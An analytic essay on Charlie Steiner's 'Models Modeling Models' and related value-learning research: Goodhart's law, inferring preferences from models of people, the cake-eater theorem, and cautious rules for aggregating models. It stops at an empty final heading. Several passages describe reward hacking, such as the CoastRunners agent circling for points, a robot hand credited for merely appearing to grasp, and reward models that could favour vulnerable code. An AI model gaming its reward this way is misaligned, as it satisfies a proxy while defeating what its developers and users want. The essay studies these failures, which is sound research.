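# Charlie Steiner's "Models Modeling Models": how inferred human preferences depend on the model of the human

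## Value learning, Goodhart's law and the missing utility function

"Models Modeling Models" is an essay by Charlie Steiner about how an AI might work out what people want, and why its answer depends on how it describes them. Steiner has a PhD in condensed matter physics and writes independently about value learning, the problem of getting an AI to infer what people want from evidence about them, instead of writing its goal by hand. The essay is the fourth of five posts in his sequence *Reducing Goodhart*, which he published on the linked discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

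The first post, "Introduction to Reducing Goodhart", sets out the problem. In "Competent Preferences", Steiner asks when an observer should credit a person with a preference (roughly, when doing so predicts a lot of behaviour while adding little complexity). "Goodhart Ethology" surveys machine-learning methods and how they go wrong. "Models Modeling Models" deals with conflicts between different descriptions of the same person, and "Goodhart: Endgame" sums up and lists unsolved problems.

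LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* topic page dates the sequence's Introduction to 26 August 2021, the next two posts to 2 and 17 September, and "Models Modeling Models" to 2 November. On 20 August 2022 Steiner announced a "very thorough edit-slash-rewrite" of the sequence. The posts kept their 2021 dates, and some comments under them quote sentences he has since cut. He also cut his fullest list of reasons for the sequence's central claim.

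Steiner says he set out to write about AI designs that escape Goodhart's law, but became convinced that this framing was making him "talk complete nonsense".

### Proxies that come apart

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes, so it can't represent preferences that run in a circle. If someone wants the orange whenever she holds the apple, and the apple whenever she holds the orange, each fruit would have to score higher than the other, so no utility function over the two fruits fits her. Splitting the outcomes more finely ("an orange, after having held an apple") can make a function fit, but with enough splitting some function will fit any behaviour, and then it explains nothing.

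If people did have utility functions, value learning would have an obvious target. But an AI couldn't observe the function itself, so it would have to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reports the economist Charles Goodhart's original observation that a statistical pattern is apt to break down once somebody relies on it "for control purposes". Goodhart's law, as now usually stated, is that optimizing a proxy tends to break its link with what it stood for. Steiner's example is a test of 100 questions that tracks how much students know. If schools are changed in whatever way raises the scores, teachers end up drilling those 100 answers and little else.

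A proxy can be learned instead of written down by a person. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of a model trained to predict how people would rate an AI's answers, which is used because asking people is slow. This is already a small piece of value learning, and OpenAI likewise warns against optimizing the proxy too much.

Steiner's sequence relies heavily on two stories. In the first, trainers gave their dolphins a fish for each piece of trash they brought out of the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard trash and rip it up before delivering it. A dolphin that tore a bag into five pieces got five fish, but the pool was no cleaner than if it had delivered the bag whole. Steiner's solution in *Goodhart: Endgame* is to inspect the entire pool before giving out any fish, which he calls simple but not easy.

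The second story is about the video game CoastRunners, in which players race boats around a course but score points by hitting targets along the route. *Faulty reward functions* describes how OpenAI trained an agent on that score, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It never finished, and as Steiner tells it, the boat was crashing and on fire the whole time. DeepMind (2020) classes this as a fault of reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards are safe if they are "potential-based", meaning that each one equals the change in some fixed measure of progress. An agent that returns to where it started then earns nothing overall (ignoring any discounting of later rewards), whereas the boat earned points on every lap of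 the lagoon.

Steiner regards both cases as easy because nobody disputes what the humans wanted. The trainers wanted a clean pool and the programmers wanted the boat to win. But even these conclusions require interpretation. The programmers built a machine to collect points, and someone who inferred their wishes directly from their actions might conclude that they wanted points. We conclude instead that they wanted the boat to finish the race and misjudged what their program would do, because that explains everything else they did far better. This interpretation is so natural that we don't notice we are making it. Steiner worries about cases where no interpretation comes so naturally.

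### The pessimistic argument

Suppose that people have a single, fixed preference function V over possible worlds, which Steiner calls their "True Values". An AI studies people and learns a function U that agrees well with V in everyday life but is not identical to it. The AI then looks for the world that scores highest on U.

The utility an AI learns to assign to a world w is U(w) = V(w) + E(w), where V is the true utility and E is the error in what the AI learned. The errors may be small among ordinary worlds, but a search for high U covers a great many worlds, including very strange ones, and favours those where E is large and positive as well as those where V is high. It may therefore select a world with high U but low V. This is one of several mechanisms by which optimising a proxy can produce bad outcomes (Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy has four). On this view, a value-learning AI is just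 a complicated proxy, and value learning looks doomed if V is a tiny target and every near miss ends badly.

A related theorem appears in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), which calls two reward functions "unhackable" if no change of behaviour can raise the expected score on one while lowering it on the other. When the agent may choose among all stochastic policies (rules of behaviour that can include chance), two functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each situation, so each non-constant reward function has a single uphill direction. If two functions have different uphill directions, some change of policy raises expected reward on one and lowers it on the other.

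This result guarantees that a harmful trade exists somewhere, but not that an optimizer will make it, and it doesn't tell us how much harm the trade would do. The same work shows that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies to choose from. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, also discusses the conditions under which maximizing a proxy does harm, so an argument that disaster follows from a difference between U and V needs a further premise. Steiner himself points out that an AI that maximizes its score in the Atari game Breakout simply becomes very good at Breakout, even though the score is a slightly inaccurate measure of what players want. The farther bricks are worth more points, so the agent goes for them first, but the game is too small to contain a perverse solution. He doubts that anyone can get the same result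 with a powerful system acting in the real world, where there is much more room for a perverse solution.

So the argument isn't airtight, but Steiner does not attack it there. He attacks its first line.

### No V to compare with

Humans, he writes, don't have their values "written in Fortran on the inside of our skulls". They are collections of atoms that do agent-like things only within a narrow band of temperatures and pressures. To get from such a system to a statement of what it wants, somebody has to make choices, and the physics does not make them. The 2021 version of the Introduction had a list of these, which survives because commenters quoted it. Whoever infers a person's preferences has to settle:

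- what state the environment is in;
- which physical system the preferences belong to (the rewritten text puts this as the question of which atoms count as part of the person);
- how to get from the behaviour of that system to a preference;
- what to do about inconsistencies, as when the person says different things at different times;
- how to extend the inferred preferences to new and different situations.

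Steiner held that there is no single privileged way to infer human preferences, and that different ways can give very different results. His example in the 2022 announcement is a reluctant addict. One observer says that the man wants heroin and that his protests are only talk. Another says that he wants to quit but a compulsion prevents him. The observers may disagree about what he wants even if they agree about every injection and protest.

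When a reader objected that people obviously do value things, Steiner answered that they have values in the plain-language sense but lack a singular utility function "any deviation from which is bad". He returned to the point in a December 2022 post titled "You should talk about 'the human's utility function' less."

### Two objections from readers

One commenter on the Introduction saw no great difficulty in preferences that vary with circumstances. He prefers apples in the ancestral environment, Doritos in the modern one, and simulated wafers that trigger artificial bliss in some transhuman future, so one can check which environment he is in before choosing his food. In his view, this requires only a coherent set of preferences within each environment and another set about which environment to be in. The second set might also shift with the environment. For example, the modern man wants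 to move to the transhuman world, while his ancestor is frightened of it and wants to be left alone. The commenter considered this one more inconsistency, no worse than the one involving the apple and the orange. He argued that any being with varying preferences would need some technique for settling such conflicts, so the problem is not specific to humans or to Goodhart's law.

Steiner rejected the premise that people are coherent within a single environment. Saying that someone prefers the apple summarizes a tendency to act in ways that make sense given that preference, and the tendency is sometimes irrational. The commenter's scheme also builds a large utility function out of smaller local ones, and those at the lowest level must come directly from facts about the person. Unless people act as rational utility maximizers at that level, the original difficulty remains, because there are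 no smaller functions to build from.

This seems right as far as it goes, but the commenter needs to decide where one environment ends and the next begins, which is itself an interpretive choice. For example, the times before and after an argument with one's brother could count as one environment or two. The inconsistencies return if the divisions are coarse, but if they are fine enough, every act is coherent in an environment of its own, which again rescues the utility function only in an empty sense.

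The commenter's view can survive the fact that people are irrational, because he could say that they have a utility function in each environment and make mistakes in following it. Steiner partly grants this when he calls it legitimate to try to get better at inferring utility functions, provided that somebody specifies what "better" means. Specifying that requires a theory of which acts are mistakes, which the two observers of the addict lack. Steiner's reply didn't address the commenter's last point, about a technique for settling inconsistencies, but he could gladly have accepted it. If everyone needs such a technique, and the facts about a person's choices don't supply it, then somebody must choose it, and an AI able to move people from one environment to another could obtain very different verdicts by choosing a different technique.

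A second commenter questioned the logic of the claim. He took Steiner to be discussing a family of models that describe a human as an agent with beliefs and desires, where the desires are parameters to fit. No setting of the parameters describes a real human perfectly, so in one sense there are trivially no True Values, a point he called uncontroversial and boring. He argued that Steiner's list of choices doesn't support the more interesting claim that no setting comes close to predicting the human well enough. The list shows that good parameters are hard to find or define, but they may still exist.

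In the thread, Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against a naive framing in which we assume that humans have a utility function and then grade the AI against it. The commenter objected that Steiner seemed to be calling the framing wrong because it was hard to apply. Steiner thanked him and said that he needed to make his own claims clearer.

Judging by the thread alone, the commenter has the stronger argument, but neither of his two readings is the claim Steiner needs. The addict's case suggests that several models of him are good enough, rather than none, and that they disagree about what he wants. Steiner comes close to saying this in *Goodhart: Endgame*, where he supposes that someone knows the exact state of his brain and that different inferences about his desires are still possible. If so, more evidence won't remove the difficulty, because missing information isn't the cause.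 In the rewritten Introduction, Steiner also denies outright that True Values are hidden inside people and merely hard to reach, which reads like an answer to this comment.

The claim that there is no ready-made V is still an assertion, supported mostly by a single example. Someone who believes in V could reply that one of the rival models is the best, and that V is whatever that model contains. In the final post, Steiner challenges such readers to state how their favourite procedure models humans and why that way is good, then compare it with some reasonable alternatives. The challenge is fair, but it shifts the burden of proof to them rather than proving his claim. Even if there is no ready-made V, it may still be possible to make one. Stuart Armstrong, whom Steiner credits with many of the sequence's ideas, described human values on a Future of Life Institute podcast as contradictory and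 underdefined, and proposed to synthesize a utility function from them anyway.

The second commenter also gave a reason to doubt that giving up V makes things easier. He read Goodhart's law as an impossibility result, which is stronger when it holds under more favorable assumptions. If optimizing a proxy fails even when true values exist, then taking them away should make matters worse, or at least different. "Different" seems more accurate, because the pessimistic argument concludes that the world will score badly on V, and without V that conclusion is meaningless, whether or not anybody would want the resulting world. The blogger nostalgebraist had run into the same problem a year earlier in *Recursive Goodhart's Law* (2020): showing that optimizing a proxy made things worse requires a standard to judge by, and any such standard, examined closely, has Goodhart problems of its own. Steiner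 told the commenter that the big question was how to talk formally about misalignment without assuming a unique standard for judging the results.

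## How a preference is read off a model of a person

If people have no ready-made V, then for Steiner a preference comes from a model, a simplified description of a person, with states, actions and wants, that an observer uses to explain and predict what the person does. The observer starts with behaviour, chooses a model, and looks for the wants that make the model fit. The data determine the answer once the model is fixed, but a different model might have given a different answer. In the dolphin story we immediately think in terms of a few variables (how much trash is in the pool, whether a dolphin is delivering any, whether it got a fish), which make it easy to express that the trainers want a clean pool. A model of the same afternoon in terms of muscle contractions would have no variable for the state of the pool, so it could not express that want.

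When Steiner says "I like dancing", he has in mind a model whose states are chunks of a day, such as playing computer games or taking the bus. Seeing and hearing a short scene is enough to tell which state he is in. "I like tasting sugar" relies on a different model, with brief states such as feeling sandpaper or stretching his back. That model covers only his body and whatever is touching it. English speakers follow the change in the meaning of "like" without noticing, just as they understand that "they" refers to the workers in "workers put down the boxes because they were tired".

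The sugar model represents an evening of dancing as a few thousand sensations of feet, heat and breath, none of which is "dancing". An AI that had learned both models perfectly still wouldn't know how much sugar an evening of dancing was worth to the person. Steiner calls comparing preferences across models an open problem.

The two models of the reluctant addict are more alike. They can have the same states (craving, injecting, talking to a doctor) and the same time scale, and differ only in whether his injections express what he wants or result from a compulsion. Both predict that he will inject tonight and say tomorrow that he regrets it. But an AI using the first model would help him get heroin, while one using the second would help him quit.

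An AI can acquire one of these models without anybody choosing it. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind gives an example in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. Someone with an addiction rates an AI's answers and dislikes being told no, so training on those ratings reinforces the addiction. Dragan lists this among the ways people give "wrong feedback with respect to what they want". Calling the feedback wrong assumes the compulsion model, since a developer who took the ratings at face value would see no mistake.

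### Competent preferences

Steiner credits a person with a preference if doing so helps to predict what the person does. A person "competently" prefers two bananas to one if a model in which they have that preference predicts their actions reliably in many contexts. If their answer changes with the wording of the question, or with whether they read the arguments for or against bananas first, the preference is incompetent, even if they sincerely profess it.

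Steiner suggests that one could make this exact by subtracting a model's complexity in bits from its predictive usefulness in bits over some period. Suppose a woman takes two bananas rather than one on 95 of 100 occasions. An observer who treats each choice as a coin toss needs 100 bits to record them all. An observer who gives two bananas a 95% chance needs only about 29, a saving of 71. If writing the preference into the model takes 20 bits, the model scores 51 bits overall. But if she takes two bananas on only 55 occasions, the best such model saves less than one bit, which is not enough to justify the 20 bits of added complexity.

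A reader wondered whether this test makes preferences impossible to violate. If an AI only ever gives a man one banana, "he prefers two, except when the AI gives him one" might predict how many he gets better than "he prefers two" does. Steiner replied that competence doesn't depend on how often people get what they want. A man who has only ever had one banana can competently prefer two, if the preference explains how he has reacted to his life. Competence also doesn't measure importance, since people can be vague about what they value most and quite consistent about trivial exchanges.

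The most accurate model of a person might be a simulation of atoms with no wants in it, so Steiner considers only agent-shaped models, which describe a system as having wants and acting on them. He also thinks these models should include something like human limitations. Some physically possible sequence of movements would let him cure cancer, but he doesn't perform it. A model that counted that sequence among his available actions would imply that he prefers cancer to exist.

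Steiner leaves much of this unspecified. He calls the definition of the agent-shaped set "somewhat magical", meaning that he thinks it should be possible but doesn't know how to do it. He asks readers to use common sense about which actions are available. He doesn't fix the period over which to score predictions, and he acknowledges that the results depend partly on choices such as a prior or a programming language for measuring complexity. He also assumes there is a way to tell whether two preferences conflict when they belong to models with different states, but he doesn't supply one.

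Even so, the test can make some progress with the addict. Suppose that on Monday morning he pays for a lock to keep himself from the drug. The compulsion model makes this unsurprising, and the other model doesn't. An observer who thinks his protests are only talk could add to the other model that he also wants to look as if he is trying, but that takes extra bits to describe, and too many such additions would make the model too complex to prefer. Most ordinary arguments about people's motives work roughly this way. However, a theorem from four years before Steiner's post shows that simplicity alone isn't enough to infer a person's preferences.

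### The cake eater

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) from someone's behaviour. It assumes the observer already knows the person's policy π, which is what the person would do in every situation. The observer must split π into a reward function R, which contains what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the policy if p(R) = π.

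Consider a woman who eats cake every night. At least four pairs fit her, and they call for very different kinds of help.

| Reading | What she wants | How she acts on it | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Cake | Does what scores highest | Bring cake |
| Anti-rational | To avoid cake | Does what scores lowest | Take the cake away |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Eats cake regardless of her wants | No help is better than any other |
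| Weak-willed | To eat less cake | Resolves to stop, then gives in | Keep cake out of the house |

Economists and AI researchers take versions of the last reading seriously. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (2019) contrasts the usual rational-actor model with a dual-system model, in which a fast, automatic system influences people's decisions.

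The first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that outputs the policy π whatever the reward. This ambiguity is worse than the familiar ones in inverse reinforcement learning. Some of those are harmless, such as doubling every reward, and some disappear once one has watched an optimal agent in enough environments. Here the observer already knows what the woman would do in every situation, so watching her can't resolve the ambiguity.

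The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Take any pair that fits the woman. A short program can run its planner on its reward and recover π. From π, another short program can build the rational pair, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both parts gives the anti-rational pair. For the indifferent pair, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner just outputs π. All three therefore satisfy

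K(p, R) ≤ K(simplest pair that fits) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is small in any reasonable programming language. The sign reversal also works on the weak-willed pair. It yields a woman who wants more cake but whose planner reverses that want before applying the usual human weakness. This pair is about as simple as the original, so simplicity can't tell a sensible reward function from its exact opposite.

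Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair must include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human wants would have to include all such facts. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. The main result doesn't depend on the conjecture, because Occam's razor still wouldn't select the reasonable pair if it were just as simple as the others.

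The proof doesn't rule out a programming language in which the intended pair has the shortest description, but designing one would mean building the answer into the language. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's plain-language version of the argument, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He considered it only suggestive for regularization, the general practice of penalizing complexity in machine learning.

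### Looking inside the head

Knowing the mechanism behind an agent's behaviour doesn't always settle what the agent prefers. In Armstrong's plain-language version, the agent's whole program is known. It presses one button until an outsider presses a button called X, then switches to another. X could be coercive brain surgery that overrides what the agent wants, a release from social obligations that were holding it back, or a change in what gives it pleasure, and the program would be the same in each case.

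An appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann gives a little more reason for hope. In its example, Alice calls in a hand of poker that she will very probably win, although Bob has been betting with great confidence. She may want his money and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. If her algorithm computes the odds from the cards, she appears to want money, and if it computes them from Bob's confidence, she appears to want to flatter him. But this works only if we know that the part of the algorithm labelled "cards" really represents cards, and the parts of a brain have no labels.

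Shah ran into this difficulty in an experiment he described in an interview with Daniel Filan. He trained neural networks to infer a planner and a reward function together from the behaviour of simulated people in small grid worlds. Without further assumptions, the inferred planner and reward function together reproduced the behaviour, but optimizing the learned reward earned about zero real reward on average, the same as optimizing a random reward function. He got better results by adding assumptions about the people that did not come from the data. In one version he started the planner close to optimal, and in another he supplied the true rewards for some of the tasks and assumed that the same planner applied to the rest.

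### Do agent-shaped models escape the theorem?

All the pairs in the theorem predict the woman's behaviour perfectly, so Steiner's score can separate them only by complexity. The degenerate pairs are simple enough to score well, so the restriction to agent-shaped models has to rule them out.

Requiring the model to be agent-shaped removes the indifferent reading, because a system that wants nothing isn't agent-shaped. It removes the anti-rational reading only if acting on a want means generally acting in its favour, a reasonable definition that also assumes something about how rational people are. Requiring human limitations may remove the extreme version of the rational reading, in which the woman wants exactly what she does in every situation. Steiner calls the view that people want whatever they do "unpalatable". Two agent-shaped readings remain. In both, the woman has ordinary failings,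 but in one she likes cake and in the other she wishes she could stop eating it.

So the restriction gets around the theorem only if somebody builds a view of human rationality into it, and Steiner doesn't specify that view. I doubt he would consider this a failure, since he thinks the choice of view should depend on how people want to be modelled, which an AI would also have to infer.

Assuming full rationality would be simpler, but a person's behaviour would still fit more than one explanation. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, behaviour alone can't separate a person's rewards from her beliefs and her discounting of the future. The woman might not care about her health at sixty, or might not believe that cake affects it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that an observer may be unable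 to predict an agent's decisions in a new environment, even when the observer knows what the agent is maximizing and the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment. In their example, two possible world models for a medical AI agree on everything observed, yet favour opposite treatments once another drug fixes the patients' blood pressure. An observer can sometimes rule out certain decisions in a new environment, but can't rule out either treatment in this example.

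Armstrong answers in *Humans interpreting humans* that people model one another in very similar ways. If somebody turns red, shouts at you and punches you, nearly everyone will conclude that he is angry, and he will probably agree. Armstrong thinks this is because people judge others with much the same mental machinery they use on themselves. He therefore adds the assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about that other person. He calls such assumptions normative because observation alone can't establish them.

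This rules out the stranger readings of the cake eater, since hardly anyone would take her for an anti-rational cake hater. It helps less with the addict, about whom human observers disagree. Armstrong concedes that the agreement is imperfect and varies between cultures and individuals. A commenter argued that even if we all agree a man is angry, an outsider to our species would still have to find out whether this meant a friend's passing tantrum or a commitment to kill. If the shared model is mostly a set of shared words, an AI must still work out what those words refer to.

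### Modelling what an evaluator believes

A strong assumption about people can let us infer their preferences even when they have false beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) begins with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave the hand credit when it was only in front of the ball. If we know that an evaluator believed the hand was grasping the ball, we can treat her praise as evidence that she values grasping.

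In their mathematics, each course of events, or outcome, has a list of features, and the person gives each feature a weight. The true value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The person's rating uses the same weights but the features she believes are present. Her belief model consists of the relevant features, how strongly each is present in any outcome, and how strongly she believes it to be present in what she sees. If we know this model, the ratings determine the value of every outcome up to some ambiguity. The only ambiguity left comes from changes in the weights that would keep all her ratings the same but alter the value of some possible outcome. It disappears if, for instance, adding, subtracting and scaling the feature lists she believes in can produce the true list for every possible outcome.

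In one of their examples, a child, also called Alice, rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 are enough to recover her weights on those features, which are −2, 2, 1 and −1. In another example, an evaluator rates blocks of code and misses the security vulnerability in the only block that has one. Her ratings then fit any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one, so an AI might learn to write code with vulnerabilities. Adding a block whose vulnerability she does notice makes the correct weights recoverable, even though she still misreads the other block.

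This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Lang and Forré assume much of what, according to the theorem, can't be inferred from behaviour. They assume that the evaluator's ratings follow her values exactly and that we know her beliefs, even if those beliefs are false. They later allow a broader model of her beliefs, provided it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. But an addict who fully understands heroin and rates it highly in the moment has no false belief to correct. Lang and Forré also point out that many belief models can represent the same values and ratings, including a trivial one whose only feature is "goodness".

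### Models or subagents?

The first commenter in the main thread under "Models Modeling Models", apparently Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who focuses on brain algorithms, suggested that Steiner could make practically every point in the post without the word "model". He proposed saying instead that people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict, especially out of distribution (in situations unlike those from which the models were learned). For example, in the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley kills one person but saves several, his preference for saving lives conflicts with his preference for not killing. He called this basically a "subagent" perspective, which treats a person as a group of smaller agents.

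Steiner accepted the rephrasing but wouldn't use it exclusively, because people with very different views also talk that way. Any physical system has several descriptions, he replied, including a thermostat. Reconciling them might look a bit like bargaining, but the descriptions of a thermostat don't model each other or bargain on their own behalf. People do sometimes behave as if they were made of subagents, as when they reward themselves for chores or hide temptations from themselves. But his two preferences in the trolley problem don't seem like that to him, and he isn't about to push the lever one way for a while in exchange for pushing it the other way later. People who talk about subagents usually mean a couple of dozen mostly distinct entities, he said, whereas he had in mind something like 10^4, mostly overlapping. (In *Goodhart: Endgame* he calls learning many separate models largely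 a theoretical convenience, so the number isn't an engineering plan.)

The commenter thought Steiner had missed his point. He distinguished Activity A, thinking about how an AI will form a model of what a human wants, from Activity B, thinking about "the gears underlying human intelligence and motivation". He said that Steiner did A every day, that he himself did B, and that he was only pointing out a parallel between them. Steiner agreed that his reply had been at least ambiguous about this, but said he didn't think the parallel was very deep.

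They agree that people's preferences conflict and that an AI will need some model of them. They leave unsettled how much Activity B could help with Activity A. If neuroscientists found that craving and planning ran on separate circuits, an AI would have a good reason to discard models that treat the addict as a single reasoner. That would be some evidence against Steiner's comparison with the thermostat, because some descriptions would match the addict's brain better than others. But someone would still have to decide whether to count the craving as part of what he wants or as something that gets in his way.

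## What an AI should do when models of a person disagree

A tic-tac-toe player can picture the whole board and every way the game might end. If she wants to win, that settles which endings she prefers, and an AI helping her has little to arbitrate. Nobody can picture a whole galaxy in that detail, and Steiner points out that evolution couldn't fit it into our genes either. People understand small parts of it, or simple properties of the whole, and apply their preferences to those. For example, someone may want many more happy people to exist and also want wild places left alone. In her own county she can mostly have both. An AI settling a galaxy has to decide, planet by planet, how much of one to give up for the other, and nothing she has done shows what tradeoff she would accept. A utility function would already specify that tradeoff, so this kind of conflict doesn't arise for anyone who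 assumes people have one.

An AI can settle such conflicts badly without getting any single preference wrong. Steiner imagines an AI that breaks every seemingly even deadlock between moral intuitions by picking whichever answer leads to the most paperclips. People might have accepted any one of these decisions, since they were evenly torn. The fault is in the tie-breaking rule, and nobody would find it by checking the decisions one at a time.

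An AI with no hidden goals of its own can also fail by weighing models of a person badly. Steiner finds it obvious that he shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar continually. He could call this a view about how to weigh two models of himself, or an ordinary preference in a more detailed model that covers both sensations and evenings out. But he doesn't want the most detailed model possible, because it would tend to imply that he wants whatever he does. Somebody has to choose the level of detail before weighing anything, and he thinks the choice should follow the person's own wishes.

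### Preferences about being modelled

Steiner calls a person's preferences about how an AI infers her preferences "meta-preferences". They cover how she wants to be modelled, which of her wants she endorses ("I wish I didn't want cigarettes") and how she would settle conflicts between them. Like other preferences, they have to be inferred from her words and actions, have a limited scope and can conflict.

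Learning how a person wants to be modelled is circular, because an AI already needs a model of that person to interpret what they say and do. Steiner had encountered this problem in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences* (2020), eighteen months before the sequence. He asked which model of humans we should use if values exist only as parts of some such model, and answered that we should use the one humans think is best. But finding out which one they think is best requires a model of humans that includes their preferences about models, and choosing that model requires yet another model.

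Steiner saw two ways to stop the recursion of meta-preferences. One is to look for a model that the people it describes would choose. The other is to stop after a few layers, as people do in conversation. For example, a driver flashes her headlights to tell another driver to check his. This works because she expects him to work out why she did it, but neither of them carries on such reasoning for long, and the innermost layer (she flashes when someone's lights look wrong) can be quite crude. Steiner liked the analogy but did not fully trust it, because each deeper layer in communication is simpler than the one around it, whereas he feared that with meta-preferences the recursion "explodes rather than converging".

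In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner calls the self-reference acceptable. He writes that people may want an AI to reason about them in a particular way, and that they need no deep justification for it. He rejects the alternative of deriving the right model of people from principles that take no account of them.

Testing a model of a person by whether the person it describes would approve of it is circular. That seems fair, since every justification stops somewhere, but more than one model can pass the test. Suppose a reluctant addict tells an AI that his craving isn't really him. If the AI starts from a model in which he simply wants heroin, it will dismiss this as mere talk, and the man that model describes would be happy with it because it gets him heroin. If the AI starts from a model in which the craving is a compulsion, it will take the same statement as confirmation. Both models pass, so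 the AI can't use the test to choose between them.

Steiner accepts that the end point depends on the starting point. He says some of this dependence is essential, because even the decision to learn the values of humans, rather than those of evolution, comes before any learning. He wants to understand the process better and make sure it leads somewhere sensible. In the addict's case, that probably means designers would have to choose the starting model partly by looking at where it leads.

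The person's preferences may also change in the process. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect psychological evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for it. People view a medical treatment more favorably when its results are given as survival rates instead of death rates. After choosing between two things, they tend to value the chosen one more, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. Few people have firm views on how an AI should model them, so an AI that asks may partly create the preference they report.

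### Staying where the models agree

A crucial meta-preference for Steiner is a kind of conservatism, the wish to keep the world inside the domain of validity of our preferences. He defines this domain in two ways. In the simpler version, a model comes with a label for where it applies. Newtonian mechanics, for example, might be labeled as unsuitable above a tenth of the speed of light. Such labels suit limited brains but are clumsy in abstract arguments. In the other version, the domain of validity is wherever many models of a person broadly agree, and we trust the models less the more they disagree.

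The models have to agree about what the person wants. Even if two models always predict the same behaviour and usually attribute the same wants to a person, any situation in which they attribute utterly different wants lies outside the domain. A familiar situation can therefore lie outside it, as the addict's ordinary Tuesday evening does. The definition also depends on which models count as reasonable, because if we admit enough strange ones, the models will agree on nothing.

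To show what could tempt an AI to leave the domain, Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine of them rate a certain meal 2 out of 10, and the last rates it 1,000 out of 10. Compare a meal that all ten rate 7:

| Rule for combining the ratings | Strange meal | Ordinary meal | Meal served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.8 | 7 | Strange |
| Median | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
| Minimum | 2 | 7 | Ordinary |
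| Mean minus one standard deviation | about −198 | 7 | Ordinary |

An AI that uses the mean and searches through enough meals will keep finding ones like this, because one extremely high rating is the easiest way to get a high average. Steiner wants a rule that gives more weight to pessimistic answers or penalizes variance on the high side, but he doesn't settle on a formula. The last row shows why the formula matters. The standard deviation of the ratings is about 299, so the penalty puts the strange meal's score far below any model's rating of it. An AI using that rule would choose a meal that all ten models rate 1 over the strange meal, even though every model rates the strange meal higher.

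Steiner doesn't think an AI loses much by being cautious. In *Goodhart: Endgame* he denies that there is an "indescribable heavenworld" hidden where the models disagree. He thinks the whole notion of human preferences breaks down there.

### Could a Bayesian be cautious too?

Steiner claims that this caution makes sense only if no model is the true one. If one of the ten were true but we didn't know which, he argues, we should update on the evidence and then average the models, weighting each by its probability. With equal weights, the strange meal averages 101.8, so we would choose it.

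But a Bayesian needn't use equal weights. If p is the probability that the tenth model is right, the strange meal has an expected rating of 2 + 998p, which is below 7 when p is less than about one in two hundred. Anyone who has eaten thousands of meals, none of them nearly that good, has reason to use a much smaller p. She could also treat the rating of 1,000 as a noisy measurement and shrink it towards the normal range, especially if the meal was found by searching for extreme ratings. Either way, she still averages as Steiner says she should, and she orders the ordinary meal.

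Uncertainty alone won't make her cautious, however. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare two ways of turning an uncertain reward r into a single number:

optimistic: β log E[exp(r/β)]

pessimistic: −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here E is the average over the possible rewards, and β sets how far the result may move from the mean. The optimistic formula never gives less than the mean. It comes from a Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning, which assumes that the probability of an answer being optimal rises exponentially with its reward. The pessimistic formula comes from imagining an adversary who picks the distribution of rewards but incurs a penalty for departing from what we believe, and it never gives more than the mean. With β at 10, the strange meal scores about 977 by the optimistic formula and about 3 by the pessimistic one.

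The familiar cautious rules are special cases of the pessimistic formula. The formula approaches the mean as β grows without limit and the minimum as β shrinks to zero. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the formula equals the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Ratings of nine 2s and a 1,000 are far from a bell curve, and Hahami and colleagues warn that in such cases subtracting a multiple of the variance can give a score below every member's rating, as a similar penalty did in the table.

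So Steiner's claim is too strong. Someone who believes in True Values can refuse the strange meal because she doubts the tenth model. But if she grants that the tenth model is as likely as the others and accepts its rating, she can't, on Bayesian grounds, refuse the meal merely because the models disagree. Steiner can, because he doesn't want to live in a way that rates as bliss under one reasonable model but makes no sense under the others. Giving up True Values doesn't force anyone to be cautious, though, since an adventurous eater might have the opposite meta-preference.

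### Ensembles of reward models

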